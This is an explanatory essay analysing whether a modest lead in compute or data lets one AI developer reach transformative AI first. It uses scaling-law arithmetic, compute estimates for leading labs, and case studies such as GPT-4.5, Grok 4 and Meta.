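# Whether a small lead in compute or data brings one team to transformative AI first

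## The question, and what a lead means

A handful of companies are trying to build transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the economy and research would be at least comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. They buy similar chips, hire from the same pool of researchers and train their systems in similar ways. Suppose two of them are alike except that one has 20 percent more computing power. Does that company build transformative AI first? If so, how much sooner, and does being first still matter once the second company has built it too?

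Researchers disagree about whether a small lead in compute or data brings one team to transformative AI first, partly because people use "lead" to mean several different things.

### What goes into a model

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training adjusts the numbers until the outputs are good. This takes *compute*, the computing power a developer can use for experiments, for training, and for running finished models (which engineers call inference). Engineers often count compute in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The common yardstick is the Nvidia H100, a chip that on paper performs 1,979 trillion low-precision operations a second, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. Epoch AI converts other chips into H100-equivalents, and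 its *AI Chip Users* (2026) counts one of Google's TPUv7 chips as about 2.3.

Training happens in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns from a very large body of text and other data to predict what comes next. Its *loss*, or log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. If the model assigns a probability of one half to the word that actually comes next, its loss on that word is ln 2, or about 0.69; at a probability of one quarter, the loss is about 1.39. *Reinforcement learning* usually comes afterwards. The model attempts a task, such as repairing a faulty program, a grader scores the result, and training makes the steps that led to high scores more likely.

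Pretraining and reinforcement learning need different data, so a developer can have plenty of one kind but not enough of the other. Pretraining uses what people have already written and recorded, which contains a lot of information about how people talk and behave. Reinforcement learning needs tasks, somewhere to attempt them and a reliable way to score the attempts, and much of its data is generated only when the model acts.

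Better data and algorithms let a developer train an equally capable model with fewer operations. *Effective compute* accounts for this by multiplying compute by the efficiency gains. In the opening example, the company with fewer chips matches its rival's effective compute once its methods are 20 percent more efficient than its rival's.

### Three kinds of lead

An *input lead* means having more compute or better data than any rival. A *capability lead* means having a model that can do more than any rival's model. A *time lead* is how long the nearest rival needs to reach the leader's current level. It is easy to infer a capability lead from an input lead, or a time lead from a capability lead, but either inference can be wrong.

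Five companies have been able to spend billions on a single leading model, but in May 2026 the Second Thoughts newsletter essay *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* counted only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, as setting the pace. It also described a near-consensus among insiders, around the start of 2026, that Anthropic had pulled ahead in the areas that mattered. At that time Anthropic had less compute than OpenAI and probably less than Google DeepMind. Insider opinion is weak evidence, much of it concerned coding tools, and OpenAI had largely caught up by spring. Still, the episode suggests that a compute lead of this size does not determine who has the best model.

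Getting from inputs to time takes only a little arithmetic. If every developer's compute grows by a factor *g* each year, and the leader has *r* times as much as its rival, the rival will have the leader's present amount after

*t* = ln *r* / ln *g* years.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. At that growth rate (*g* = 4), a 20 percent edge is a lead of 0.13 years, or about seven weeks. A 10 percent edge is a lead of less than four weeks, a threefold edge nine and a half months, and a tenfold edge twenty months. These figures count only the time the rival needs to match the leader's chips. Training its model takes the rival more time, though it may save some by learning from the leader's example. For comparison, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the best models that anyone can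 download about four months behind the best closed ones.

A company's lead in capability can grow while its lead in time stays constant. If two companies follow the same curve seven weeks apart, and effective compute quadruples every year, the leader has 1.2 times as much effective compute as the other company. If AI then takes over much of the research and effective compute starts to quadruple every month, the same seven-week lead amounts to a factor of about nine. Two people can therefore disagree about whether the gap is widening because one measures it in time and the other in capability.

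### How large the leads are now

Epoch AI estimates that five American developers had the most compute at the end of 2025. The table gives its figures, OpenAI's lead over each of the others, and the delay that lead implies if compute grows fourfold a year. SpaceXAI is Elon Musk's AI company, formerly called xAI and now part of SpaceX.

| Developer | Median estimate, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range | OpenAI's edge | Implied delay |
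|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | – | – |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 1.10× | under 1 month |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 1.46× | 3.3 months |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 1.75× | 4.8 months |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 2.83× | 9.0 months |

A "small" lead here means one between about 10 percent and threefold. By these medians, all of OpenAI's leads fall within that range.

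The ranges matter as much as the medians. Google DeepMind may well have had more compute than OpenAI; nobody outside Google knows how the company divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and other uses. The figure for Anthropic rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity against OpenAI's 1.9. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic was about 1.4-fold by that measure, but 2.4-fold by reported spending on cloud compute during 2025 ($16.3 billion against $6.8 billion). The estimates also depend on whether they include the chips on which cloud companies run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for the cloud companies' own customers. Epoch AI reckons that this choice changes the estimates by 10 to 25 percent, which could be enough to hide a real lead of 20 percent.

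Total compute is also an imperfect guide to how much goes into the next model. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving users and research and development. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent about two thirds or more of its compute bill on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If those shares applied to the fleets of December 2025, OpenAI's lead would be about 1.1-fold in research compute, compared with 1.46-fold in total compute. The estimate is rough because the shares come from different periods, but the lead in research compute could matter more than the lead in total compute for who builds the better model.

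A lead of this size can also change quickly. According to Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, the April 2026 memo forecast that Anthropic would have 3 to 4 gigawatts by the end of the year and described OpenAI's lead as widening. OpenAI had an obvious interest in that forecast. By August Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, expected both companies to end the year above 5 gigawatts, as he said in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*. In November Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimated that OpenAI's spending was growing only threefold a year. If capacity followed spending, Anthropic would close a 1.46-fold lead in about sixteen months.

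A company can also close such a gap by renting compute. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That is a quarter of the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025, more than the 20 percent in the opening example.

Most published evidence on compute and competition concerns much larger gaps. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether developers with a tenth of the compute can keep up, and tentatively concludes that they probably cannot. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Copying methods and *distillation* (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one) probably narrow a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it.

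None of this applies directly to small leads, whether it favors the leader or the follower. The difficulty of overcoming a tenfold handicap is weak evidence about how hard it is to overcome one of 20 percent. If distillation saves a distant follower several times its compute, that saving is bigger than a small lead, but a close rival has less to learn from the leader's model and might save much less.

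### Arriving first, and what follows

A team that reaches transformative AI first may or may not gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, which is an advantage large enough to dominate everyone else. A company with a seven-week time lead has the only transformative AI in the world for seven weeks. That gives it a decisive strategic advantage only if it is able and willing to do something in those weeks that its rivals cannot later undo or match.

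The contest for dominance could also begin before any team has built transformative AI, if the technologist Eric Drexler is right. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page of notes on how abruptly AI might advance, quotes his view that it is extremely implausible that high-level AI would arrive before AI that is potentially decisive in the hands of a clever and well-funded group.

On one view, a small lead becomes enormous because the team with the best AI uses it to build the next one, and so improves faster. In the purest form of this process, the *software feedback loop*, AI improves the algorithms and data used to build the next AI, with no need for more chips. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster whom Issawiki also quotes, argued that a project should innovate faster the more innovations it already has access to, so the gap between the leading project and everyone else would grow very quickly.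 Money could have a similar effect, because a company with high margins can outbid its rivals for the next batch of chips. Patel told the Dwarkesh Podcast that Anthropic's revenue had reached as much as $50 million per megawatt of compute, against a cost of $10 million to $15 million.

The opposing view is that many teams on the same path stay close together. They read the same papers and hire one another's staff, so whatever speeds up the leader soon speeds up the rest. Growth also depends on trade, which enriches the trading partners too, and a company that already makes up a large part of the world economy will struggle to keep outgrowing the rest. Issawiki includes a guess at how Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, would put the point about power. It is that the runners-up will have AI almost as capable as the winner's, can fight back with some effect, and will soon reach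 the winner's current level, though the winner will have moved on by then. Both views therefore allow for a lasting time lead, but they differ on how much advantage it gives.

Between a few more chips and a lasting advantage lie several links, and the two camps can part ways at any of them:

1. Extra compute lowers a model's loss. It may lower it so little that nobody using the model would notice.
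2. A slightly better model may do the same things slightly more reliably, or it may cross a threshold and do something that no rival's model can do at all.
3. Data on how people behave might let one developer's AI predict and persuade people better than others can. Rivals may have data that are nearly as good.
4. Data for acting strategically, which come from planning, negotiating or competing and seeing the result, may be scarce and hard to copy. Alternatively, any developer with enough compute may be able to generate them.
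5. AI that does AI research could turn a small edge into a faster rate of progress, unless the research runs short of chips for experiments or of good ideas.
6. Rivals copy. They may do so fast enough to cancel the edge, or always arrive after the leader has found something new.
7. A head start at the moment of transformative AI may give its holder time to secure a dominant position, or it may run out before the holder can put it to use.

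## How extra compute becomes a better model

When a developer trains a model with more compute, the model's loss falls along a curve that researchers can predict. Some of the loss never goes away, because nobody can predict text perfectly: a sentence that begins "My favorite food is" has many reasonable endings. The part above that floor is the *reducible loss*, and it follows a power law:

reducible loss = *A* × *C*^(−α)

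*C* is the effective compute that goes into training, and *A* and α are constants that researchers fit to experiments. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla experiments are a common source for α. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that, with the Chinchilla exponent, halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute. That puts α near 0.15, so doubling the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 10 percent, and 20 percent more compute cuts it by 2.8 percent.

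Fogelson and colleagues show that a model's error rate on a task is roughly proportional to its reducible loss, provided that mistakes are rare and independent. If the rival's model fails at 10 percent of tasks, the leader's model, with 2.8 percent less reducible loss, fails at about 9.7 percent. A customer would have to give both models tens of thousands of tasks to find out which was better.

*The Race to Efficiency* (Lu, 2025) uses a much smaller exponent, near 0.05, but applies it to the whole loss, including the irreducible part. Doubling compute then lowers the loss by 3.3 percent. The two exponents agree if about a third of the loss is reducible, because a 10 percent cut to that third lowers the whole loss by 3.3 percent.

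In Lu's analysis, cutting the loss by about a third with fixed technology would take about 3,000 times the compute. By his formula, a developer whose efficiency doubles every two years would achieve that cut in about 20 years without using more power, and one whose efficiency doubles every six months would need about six years. A one-off edge of 20 percent is small on that scale and is better measured in weeks or months.

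### From compute to months

A follower can match the leader's present model with fewer chips than the leader has now, because the follower's methods and data also improve. In the previous section's conversion, ln *r* / ln *g* years for an *r*-fold edge, *g* should therefore be the yearly growth in effective compute, which is faster than the growth in chips.

Suppose that each year a developer's compute grows fourfold, and better methods and data triple what each operation achieves. Then *g* is 12. A 20 percent edge in compute is a lead of about one month, a twofold edge about three months, and a tenfold edge about eleven. OpenAI's 1.46-fold edge over Anthropic at the end of 2025 is a lead of a little under two months, or 3.3 months counting only the growth in compute.

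A *g* of 12 may be too high. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of the public training recipes and public datasets of 2019 to 2025. Over those six years, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency grew 44-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year. If compute grows fourfold a year, *g* is then 7.5. If compute grows only threefold a year, as Josh You estimated for OpenAI's spending in late 2026, *g* is 5.6.

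| Compute edge | Cut in reducible loss | Months ahead, *g* = 12 | Months ahead, *g* = 7.5 | Months ahead, *g* = 5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | 1.5% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 1.2× | 2.8% | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 2× | 10% | 3.3 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| 3× | 16% | 5.3 | 6.5 | 7.6 |
| 10× | 30% | 11 | 14 | 16 |

The choice of growth rate changes the answer by less than half, and a 20 percent edge stays close to a month.

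A bigger worry is that progress has not been steady, and the same compute edge gives a shorter lead when everyone is improving faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) finds a break in February 2026 in the losses that OpenAI published for its own models. Before the break, loss fell by about 0.022 a year; since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. For a model with a loss of 0.8, half of it reducible, a 20 percent compute edge lowers the loss by 0.011. (The half is a guess, since OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* says that the irreducible loss is unknown.) A follower would have needed six months to make up that difference at the old pace, but needs less than one month at the new pace.

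All these conversions assume that the two developers use equally good methods, increase their effective compute equally fast, and follow the same path. The assumption about methods is fragile because a rival whose methods are 20 percent more efficient cancels a 20 percent edge. The assumption about growth is also fragile because a follower that expands faster than the leader reaches the leader's current compute sooner than the table implies, and may then overtake the leader.

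"The same path" means that both developers spend their compute on the same kinds of training in similar proportions. We cannot tell from pretraining loss whether they do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. The Chinese news site IT之家 reports his figures for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The three models have almost identical pretraining losses, but they score 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one number. A rival with a slightly weaker pretrained model has plenty of room to make up the difference later in training.

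### Where a developer's compute goes

The scaling law describes a single training run, and a developer has far more chips than one run needs. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, many of them considerably fewer. Anthropic had the equivalent of about 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025. If those chips ran at a fifth of their rated speed, they would perform 10^26 operations in about two and a half days. In practice a run occupies part of the fleet for much longer, and Anthropic trains several models a year, but the final runs still seem to use a small share of its total computing power.

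A small lead in total compute is easy to cancel where the scaling law applies most directly, in the final training run. Suppose two developers each put 10 percent of their compute into that run, and one has 20 percent more compute. The other can train an equally large model by raising its share from 10 to 12 percent. That leaves it less compute for other work, so the importance of the lead depends on what the rest of the compute was used for.

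Much of an AI company's compute serves users, as about half of OpenAI's did in 2025. A popular product brings in money for more chips but also ties up chips the company already has. If a leader has 120 units of compute and needs 60 for its customers, while a rival has 100 and needs 40, both have 60 left for building the next model.

Developers spend most of their compute budgets on experiments, according to Epoch AI. An idea that improves a small model may do nothing for a large one, so researchers have to test it at several sizes, and then test it in combination with their other planned changes. Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, has said that a developer wants to know its methods are right before it commits to a long and expensive run. Even the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which can borrow ideas from the leading companies, spend much more on experiments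 than on final training runs.

Very large training runs also take chips away from experiments. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the news site Transformer, cites Josh You's estimate that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. He said a run of 10^27 operations would have needed at least 200,000 of them, probably more. That would have tied up about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, which he thought "would be pretty irresponsible".

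A developer with 20 percent more compute will probably use most of the surplus to run more experiments, or larger ones. The benefit comes later, as better methods, and is harder to predict than the benefit of a bigger training run because most ideas fail and a few matter a great deal.

### Innovations that gain value with scale

Some improvements save the same fraction of compute on training runs of every size, while others save a larger fraction on larger runs. Epoch AI gives the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as an example of the second kind. These improvements favor the developer with more compute, who can do larger runs and so saves a larger fraction.

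Suppose a new method raises the scaling law's exponent by a tenth, from 0.150 to 0.165, and both developers adopt it. An *r*-fold edge in compute now lowers the reducible loss as much as an *r*^1.1-fold edge did under the old method. A tenfold edge is now equivalent to a 12.6-fold edge under the old method, and a threefold edge to a 3.35-fold one, but a 1.2-fold edge is equivalent to only a 1.22-fold one. Scale-dependent innovations can therefore help explain why developers with a tenth of the compute struggle, but they add almost nothing to a small lead.

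A compute lead might matter more for discovering better methods. If a new method beats the old one only above a certain size, a developer that lacks the compute to test at that size won't learn that it works. A tenfold gap could keep that developer from finding the method for a long time. A 20 percent gap could do so only if the threshold fell between the two developers' largest tests, and the one with less compute could still reach it by running fewer, bigger tests.

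Having less compute can also help a developer. Epoch AI suggests that developers with little compute have more reason to gamble on unusual ideas, while those with enormous training runs tend to use proven methods because a failure costs them so much. That argument, again, concerns tenfold gaps, and two developers with nearly equal compute face almost the same costs.

The growth estimates above are also affected by differences in how much improvements help at different scales. Patel and Han trained their models with at most 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of 10^26. If some of the improvements they tested help large models more, the 3.7-fold estimate is too low for the runs that matter here. Growth in effective compute would then exceed 7.5-fold, and the leads in the table would be shorter.

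### Where compute and results came apart

OpenAI put an unusual amount of compute into pretraining GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025 to widespread disappointment. Mr. You told Transformer he believed that OpenAI itself considered the model worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. Yet pretraining had lowered the loss as the scaling law predicted. According to IT之家, GPT-4.5 has a loss of 0.876, clearly lower than the 0.902 of OpenAI's o3, which was trained with reinforcement learning to reason better. But GPT-4.5 scores lower than o3 on Anthropic's capability index, at 137 to 149.

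Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out the same month as GPT-4.5, scores 140. Anthropic told the academic Ethan Mollick that training it took fewer than 10^26 operations and cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Simon Willison reproduced Anthropic's correction on his blog.

According to Epoch AI, most language models used to receive about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in all later training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make much better use of compute in the later stages, so an extra chip improved a model more there than in pretraining. OpenAI did not have the time or the spare compute for the experiments needed to apply those techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, so it trained GPT-5 with less total compute and got a better model.

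The blogger thezvi concludes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training, and that pretraining improved again only from GPT-5.3 onwards. The GPT-4.5 episode is therefore good evidence that a developer can lose more by using compute in the wrong place than it gains from a small lead, though it does little to show that extra compute had stopped improving models.

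xAI built its Colossus data centers at record speed and pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model. Some observers put that training run at 10^27 operations, though Transformer calls the figure dubious and notes other estimates closer to 10^26. Either way, reviewers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, and Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described the approach as brute force by a company that could get money more easily than algorithms.

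Second Thoughts takes the rental of Colossus 1 to Anthropic in May 2026 as a sign that xAI could not make use of the data center. *Compute Is Not Intelligence*, by the newsletter writer clo2xuewuliu, goes further, arguing that xAI lost despite having the largest compute advantage in the history of AI.

Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 xAI had the least compute of the five big American developers, about a third of OpenAI's. It had one enormous site and perhaps one enormous training run, but fewer chips than the others for everything else. Its failure to keep up is therefore evidence against concentrating compute in a single run, but little evidence about the value of having more compute overall.

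Meta is the better counterexample. By Epoch AI's median estimates, Meta's AI lab had 1.6 times as much compute as xAI, and Anthropic had only 1.2 times as much as Meta. According to the table, Meta's models should have trailed Anthropic's by about a month. But Second Thoughts wrote in May 2026 that Meta had never produced a leading general-purpose model, and blamed dysfunction and turnover among its leaders. In Epoch AI's list, every model that set a new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index between August 2025 and June 2026 came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

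Some of that gap might be an error in the estimate. Meta uses many of its chips to choose what people see in its apps, and Epoch AI's first-pass guess is that Meta's AI lab gets roughly half of the company's compute. But even if the lab had only half that much, the same formula would put it about four to six months behind Anthropic, which would not explain why it never had a leading model.

Compute seems to determine who can compete. The three companies that set those records also had the most compute. Google DeepMind held the record in November 2025, OpenAI took it in December and kept it through the spring, and Anthropic had it in June.

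By September OpenAI was ahead again. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. The record had risen by about 12 points in the ten months to June, so a two-point lead is roughly seven weeks of progress. That is close to the two months expected from OpenAI's 1.46-fold edge. The match could easily be luck, because the uncertainty in each score is larger than two points and Anthropic had held the record three months earlier after starting the year with fewer chips.

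### An insight that needs few chips

The scaling law applies to developers who use the same basic method, but Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects a new method. In *Foom & Doom 1* he argues that language models will never become superintelligent (far better than people at nearly everything) and that another kind of AI will, using "frighteningly little" compute. He guesses that training an AI with human-level abilities from scratch would take a thousandth of the compute that went into language models in 2022, and that one gaming graphics card might be enough.

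Byrnes's evidence is the human brain. He thinks the cortex is more or less a single learning algorithm repeated across its surface, with a design simple enough to fit in a small genome. People went from the savannah to farming, science and rockets with no change to that design. Nobody knows how the cortex works, so at least one very powerful learning algorithm is still undiscovered. Byrnes expects that once a team has a version that does anything impressive, it could reach superintelligence with at most 30 more person-years of research.

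If Byrnes is right, having 20 percent more chips than a rival gives a developer almost no advantage. A new method has its own *A* and α, so a developer's position on the old curve doesn't predict its position on the new one. He thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could train such an AI once the method was known.

The usual reply is that finding and testing insights also takes compute. Epoch AI points out that modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google, which had plenty of it. There is evidence on a much smaller scale from a project in which volunteers compete to train a small language model, NanoGPT, as fast as possible on standard hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that they cut the time from 45 minutes to under two minutes in about two years, through 82 successive improvements. The volunteers did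 this with modest hardware, which supports Byrnes's view. But two of the most active contributors said that most of their time went into ideas that did not work, and they could try so many only because each attempt took minutes.

The reply is strong for methods whose benefits appear only in large models, but weak against the method Byrnes has in mind, because anyone with a gaming card could test an algorithm that runs on one. The disagreement therefore depends on whether such an algorithm exists and whether people will find it before language models reach transformative AI by the present route. Byrnes says he does not defend his compute estimate in the essay, or his belief that language models will fall short.

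Language models might also find the insight. Byrnes compares the missing algorithm to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which might be elegant in hindsight even though everyone who looked for it had failed to find it. OpenAI reports that one of its models has begun to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. It notes that deep learning has a long history of simple insights that people missed for years, and thinks its models could start to find many of them as soon as 2027. Byrnes doubts that language models will be more than useful tools in this search. If he is wrong, the companies with the most compute have an advantage even in the search for an algorithm that needs very little compute.

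How much extra compute helps a developer find the decisive idea first depends on who else is searching. If only two developers are searching and every experiment has the same small chance of success, a developer that runs 20 percent more experiments than its rival has a 1.2/2.2, or about 55 percent, chance of finding the idea first. With three times as many experiments, its chance is 75 percent. If thousands of university groups and hobbyists can run the same experiments, a 20 percent edge over one rival hardly changes the odds. Chips would matter again once the method was public, since a company with a million chips could run at least a million copies of an AI that needs only one.

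## When a slightly better model can do something its rivals cannot

A developer with 20 percent more compute than its rival gets a model with 2.8 percent less reducible loss. But users care about what a model can do, and that difference in loss could mean a small difference in ability, a large one, or none that anyone would notice.

### Why gaps in loss shrink

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare two imaginary developers who both start with $1,000 to spend on training. One never raises its budget. The other spends 3.57 times as much each year as the year before. Both benefit equally from cheaper chips (1.4-fold a year) and better algorithms (2.8-fold a year), so effective compute grows about 3.9-fold a year for the first developer and 14-fold for the second. Each developer's loss follows the Chinchilla scaling law:

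loss = 1.7 + 1070 × *C*^(−0.155)

The 1.7 is the irreducible part. A budget of $1,000 buys about 10^20 operations, which leaves a reducible loss of 0.85. After *t* years, the gap between the two models is

gap = 0.85 × (3.9^(−0.155*t*) − 14^(−0.155*t*)).

Both terms shrink toward zero, but the big spender's shrinks faster, so a gap opens. The gap peaks at 0.20 after about 3.3 years, when the big spender is training with 70 times as much compute as the other developer and has half as much reducible loss left. The gap then narrows, falling to 0.09 after ten years, even though the big spender has about 340,000 times as much compute by then.

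That is a far larger compute gap than those between today's leading companies. With a constant edge of 20 percent, the loss gap shrinks from the start, because it is always 2.8 percent of a shrinking quantity. If both developers' effective compute grows 14-fold a year, the loss gap halves about every 20 months, while the time lead stays the same.

The evidence from real models is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that cheap models were catching up with the best ones on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. But when they grouped models by size, as a rough guide to training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing. They also limit their argument to models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text, and are unsure whether it holds for reinforcement learning, in which a model can acquire skills that no human text contains.

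The gap in ability between two models might not shrink even if the gap in their loss does. OpenAI expects that as loss approaches its floor, ever smaller reductions in loss will correspond to ever larger gains in intelligence.

### Measures with a ceiling and measures without one

In 2026 the same three researchers, now with Fogelson and Brown, corrected the argument. Fogelson and colleagues show that whether two developers converge depends on what one measures. Let *P*(*C*) be a model's score on some measure when its developer trains it with effective compute *C*. The score must change smoothly and never fall as compute rises. Two developers start with the same compute *C*₀, which then grows by a factor *a* each year for one and by a larger factor *b* for the other. The measure converges if the difference

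*P*(*b*^*t* *C*₀) − *P*(*a*^*t* *C*₀)

goes to zero over time, whatever the starting point and growth rates.

Every measure with a ceiling converges, because both scores climb toward the same limit. A measure without a ceiling converges only if it grows more slowly than log log *C*, meaning that *P*(*C*) / log log *C* goes to zero. (This second theorem also requires that the slope of *P*, plotted against log log *C*, eventually only rises or only falls.)

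The double logarithm comes from both developers' compute growing exponentially, but at different rates. The ratio of the logarithms of their compute therefore settles at log *b* / log *a*, and taking the logarithm again turns that fixed ratio into a fixed difference. For the two developers in the 2025 paper, the difference settles at 0.66.

Very few useful measures grow more slowly than log log *C*. It rises by only 7 percent when compute, *C*, grows a millionfold, from 10^20 to 10^26 operations.

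A constant edge is easier to erase than one that keeps growing, so the dividing line moves from log log *C* to log *C*. Reliability falls exactly on that line. It is often counted in nines, where 99 percent is two nines and 99.9 percent is three. The number of nines rises in proportion to log *C*, so a developer that keeps 20 percent more compute than a rival always stays about a hundredth of a nine ahead.

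Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the difference with two software engineers who use AI to write code. One checks the code at regular intervals and wants as few mistakes as possible in each stretch. Her measure is a success rate, which cannot exceed 100 percent. The other wants to hand over the longest task that the AI can finish with tolerable reliability, and that length has no ceiling. If a task takes *n* steps and the model fails at each step with a small probability ε, independently of the others, the longest task it finishes with probability *q* has

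*n* ≈ −ln *q* / ε steps.

The table applies this to a leader and a rival. The leader's error rate is 2.8 percent lower than the rival's, as a 20 percent compute edge would imply. Each row after the first shows a later stage of progress, when both models make a tenth as many mistakes as in the row above.

| Rival's error rate per step | Success on a ten-step task, rival and leader | Longest task finished half the time, rival and leader |
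|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.4% and 90.7% | 69 and 71 steps |
| 0.1% | 99.00% and 99.03% | 693 and 713 steps |
| 0.01% | 99.900% and 99.903% | 6,931 and 7,131 steps |

The leader's advantage on the ten-step task almost disappears, while its advantage in task length grows from two steps to 200 but stays at about 3 percent. A 20 percent edge would matter to the second engineer only if she had a valuable task that takes more than 6,931 steps but fewer than 7,131.

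Neither column is the true measure of ability. A note on the Effective Altruism Forum, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, describes someone whose chance of outscoring you on a maths test rises from 50 to 73 to 88 percent. Those steps are not equal gains in mathematical ability. Claims that a gap is widening or closing therefore mean little until we know which uses of the model they concern.

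### Abilities that appear at a threshold

A tiny lead could matter a great deal if an important ability appeared suddenly at a level only the leader had reached. In November 2026 OpenAI published evidence that abilities appear at particular levels of loss, which it measures on a fixed sample of its own code kept out of the training data. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. Once OpenAI's researchers moved to a model at about 0.76, it began solving open problems in mathematics one after another. OpenAI expects more abilities of this importance at around 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

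These differences in loss look small. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability of 37 percent, and the model that solved the mathematical problems gave it 47 percent.

Smooth progress in prediction can look like a sudden new ability. Fogelson and colleagues explain this with a task that requires *T* correct tokens in a row. If *L* is the reducible loss per token and mistakes are independent, the model succeeds with probability e^(−*LT*). For a long task, this probability is close to zero until *L* is very small, and then it rises fairly quickly.

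Even so, the rise is too gradual for a small lead to decide much. A 20 percent compute edge raises the leader's success rate by at most about one percentage point, on tasks where the rival succeeds about 37 percent of the time. A threefold edge adds at most six points, and a tenfold edge at most 13. If abilities appear in this way, the leader's model cannot succeed reliably at something that a close rival's model cannot do at all.

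The threshold can be sharper if mistakes are correlated because the model lacks one skill that a whole class of problems requires. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a model must learn the rules of arithmetic to predict the few tokens in its data that depend on them. If one token in a thousand depends on arithmetic, and learning the rules lowers the loss on those tokens by 2, the average loss falls by only 0.002. A 20 percent compute edge lowers the loss of a model like OpenAI's by about 0.011, so a difference in loss several times smaller than that could separate a model that can do arithmetic from one that cannot.

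But such a skill barely affects the average, so the average is a poor guide to which developer gets it first. Two developers with slightly different data could acquire several such skills in different orders, so that each has some the other lacks. A developer also can't aim for a particular threshold if, as OpenAI writes, it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss.

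OpenAI's four milestones, including the one it expects next, are about 0.1 apart on average. If that spacing is typical, a leader ahead by 0.011 has passed a milestone its rival hasn't about one-ninth of the time. Only the leader then has the new ability until the rival catches up, which takes about a month if the leader has a 20 percent edge.

### Microsoft's distance from OpenAI

Losses from different companies are usually not comparable, because each company tests its models on different text. But Microsoft, with OpenAI's permission, tested its pretrained model MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's sample of text. thezvi quotes Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, as reporting a loss of 0.819. Suleyman said this was roughly similar to the loss of the pretrained model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

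Microsoft's model has a loss 0.059 higher than the model that started solving open mathematical problems. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, writing for METR, a research group that measures what AI models can do, found that OpenAI's loss has fallen by 0.156 a year since February 2026. The gap equals about four and a half months of progress at that pace, but would have been two years and eight months at the earlier pace of 0.022 a year.

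The recent pace is uncertain because it is estimated from few models. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's estimates of the acceleration range from fourfold to tenfold, depending on how the trend is fitted. If the earlier pace was 0.022 a year under every fit, Microsoft's gap is three to eight months.

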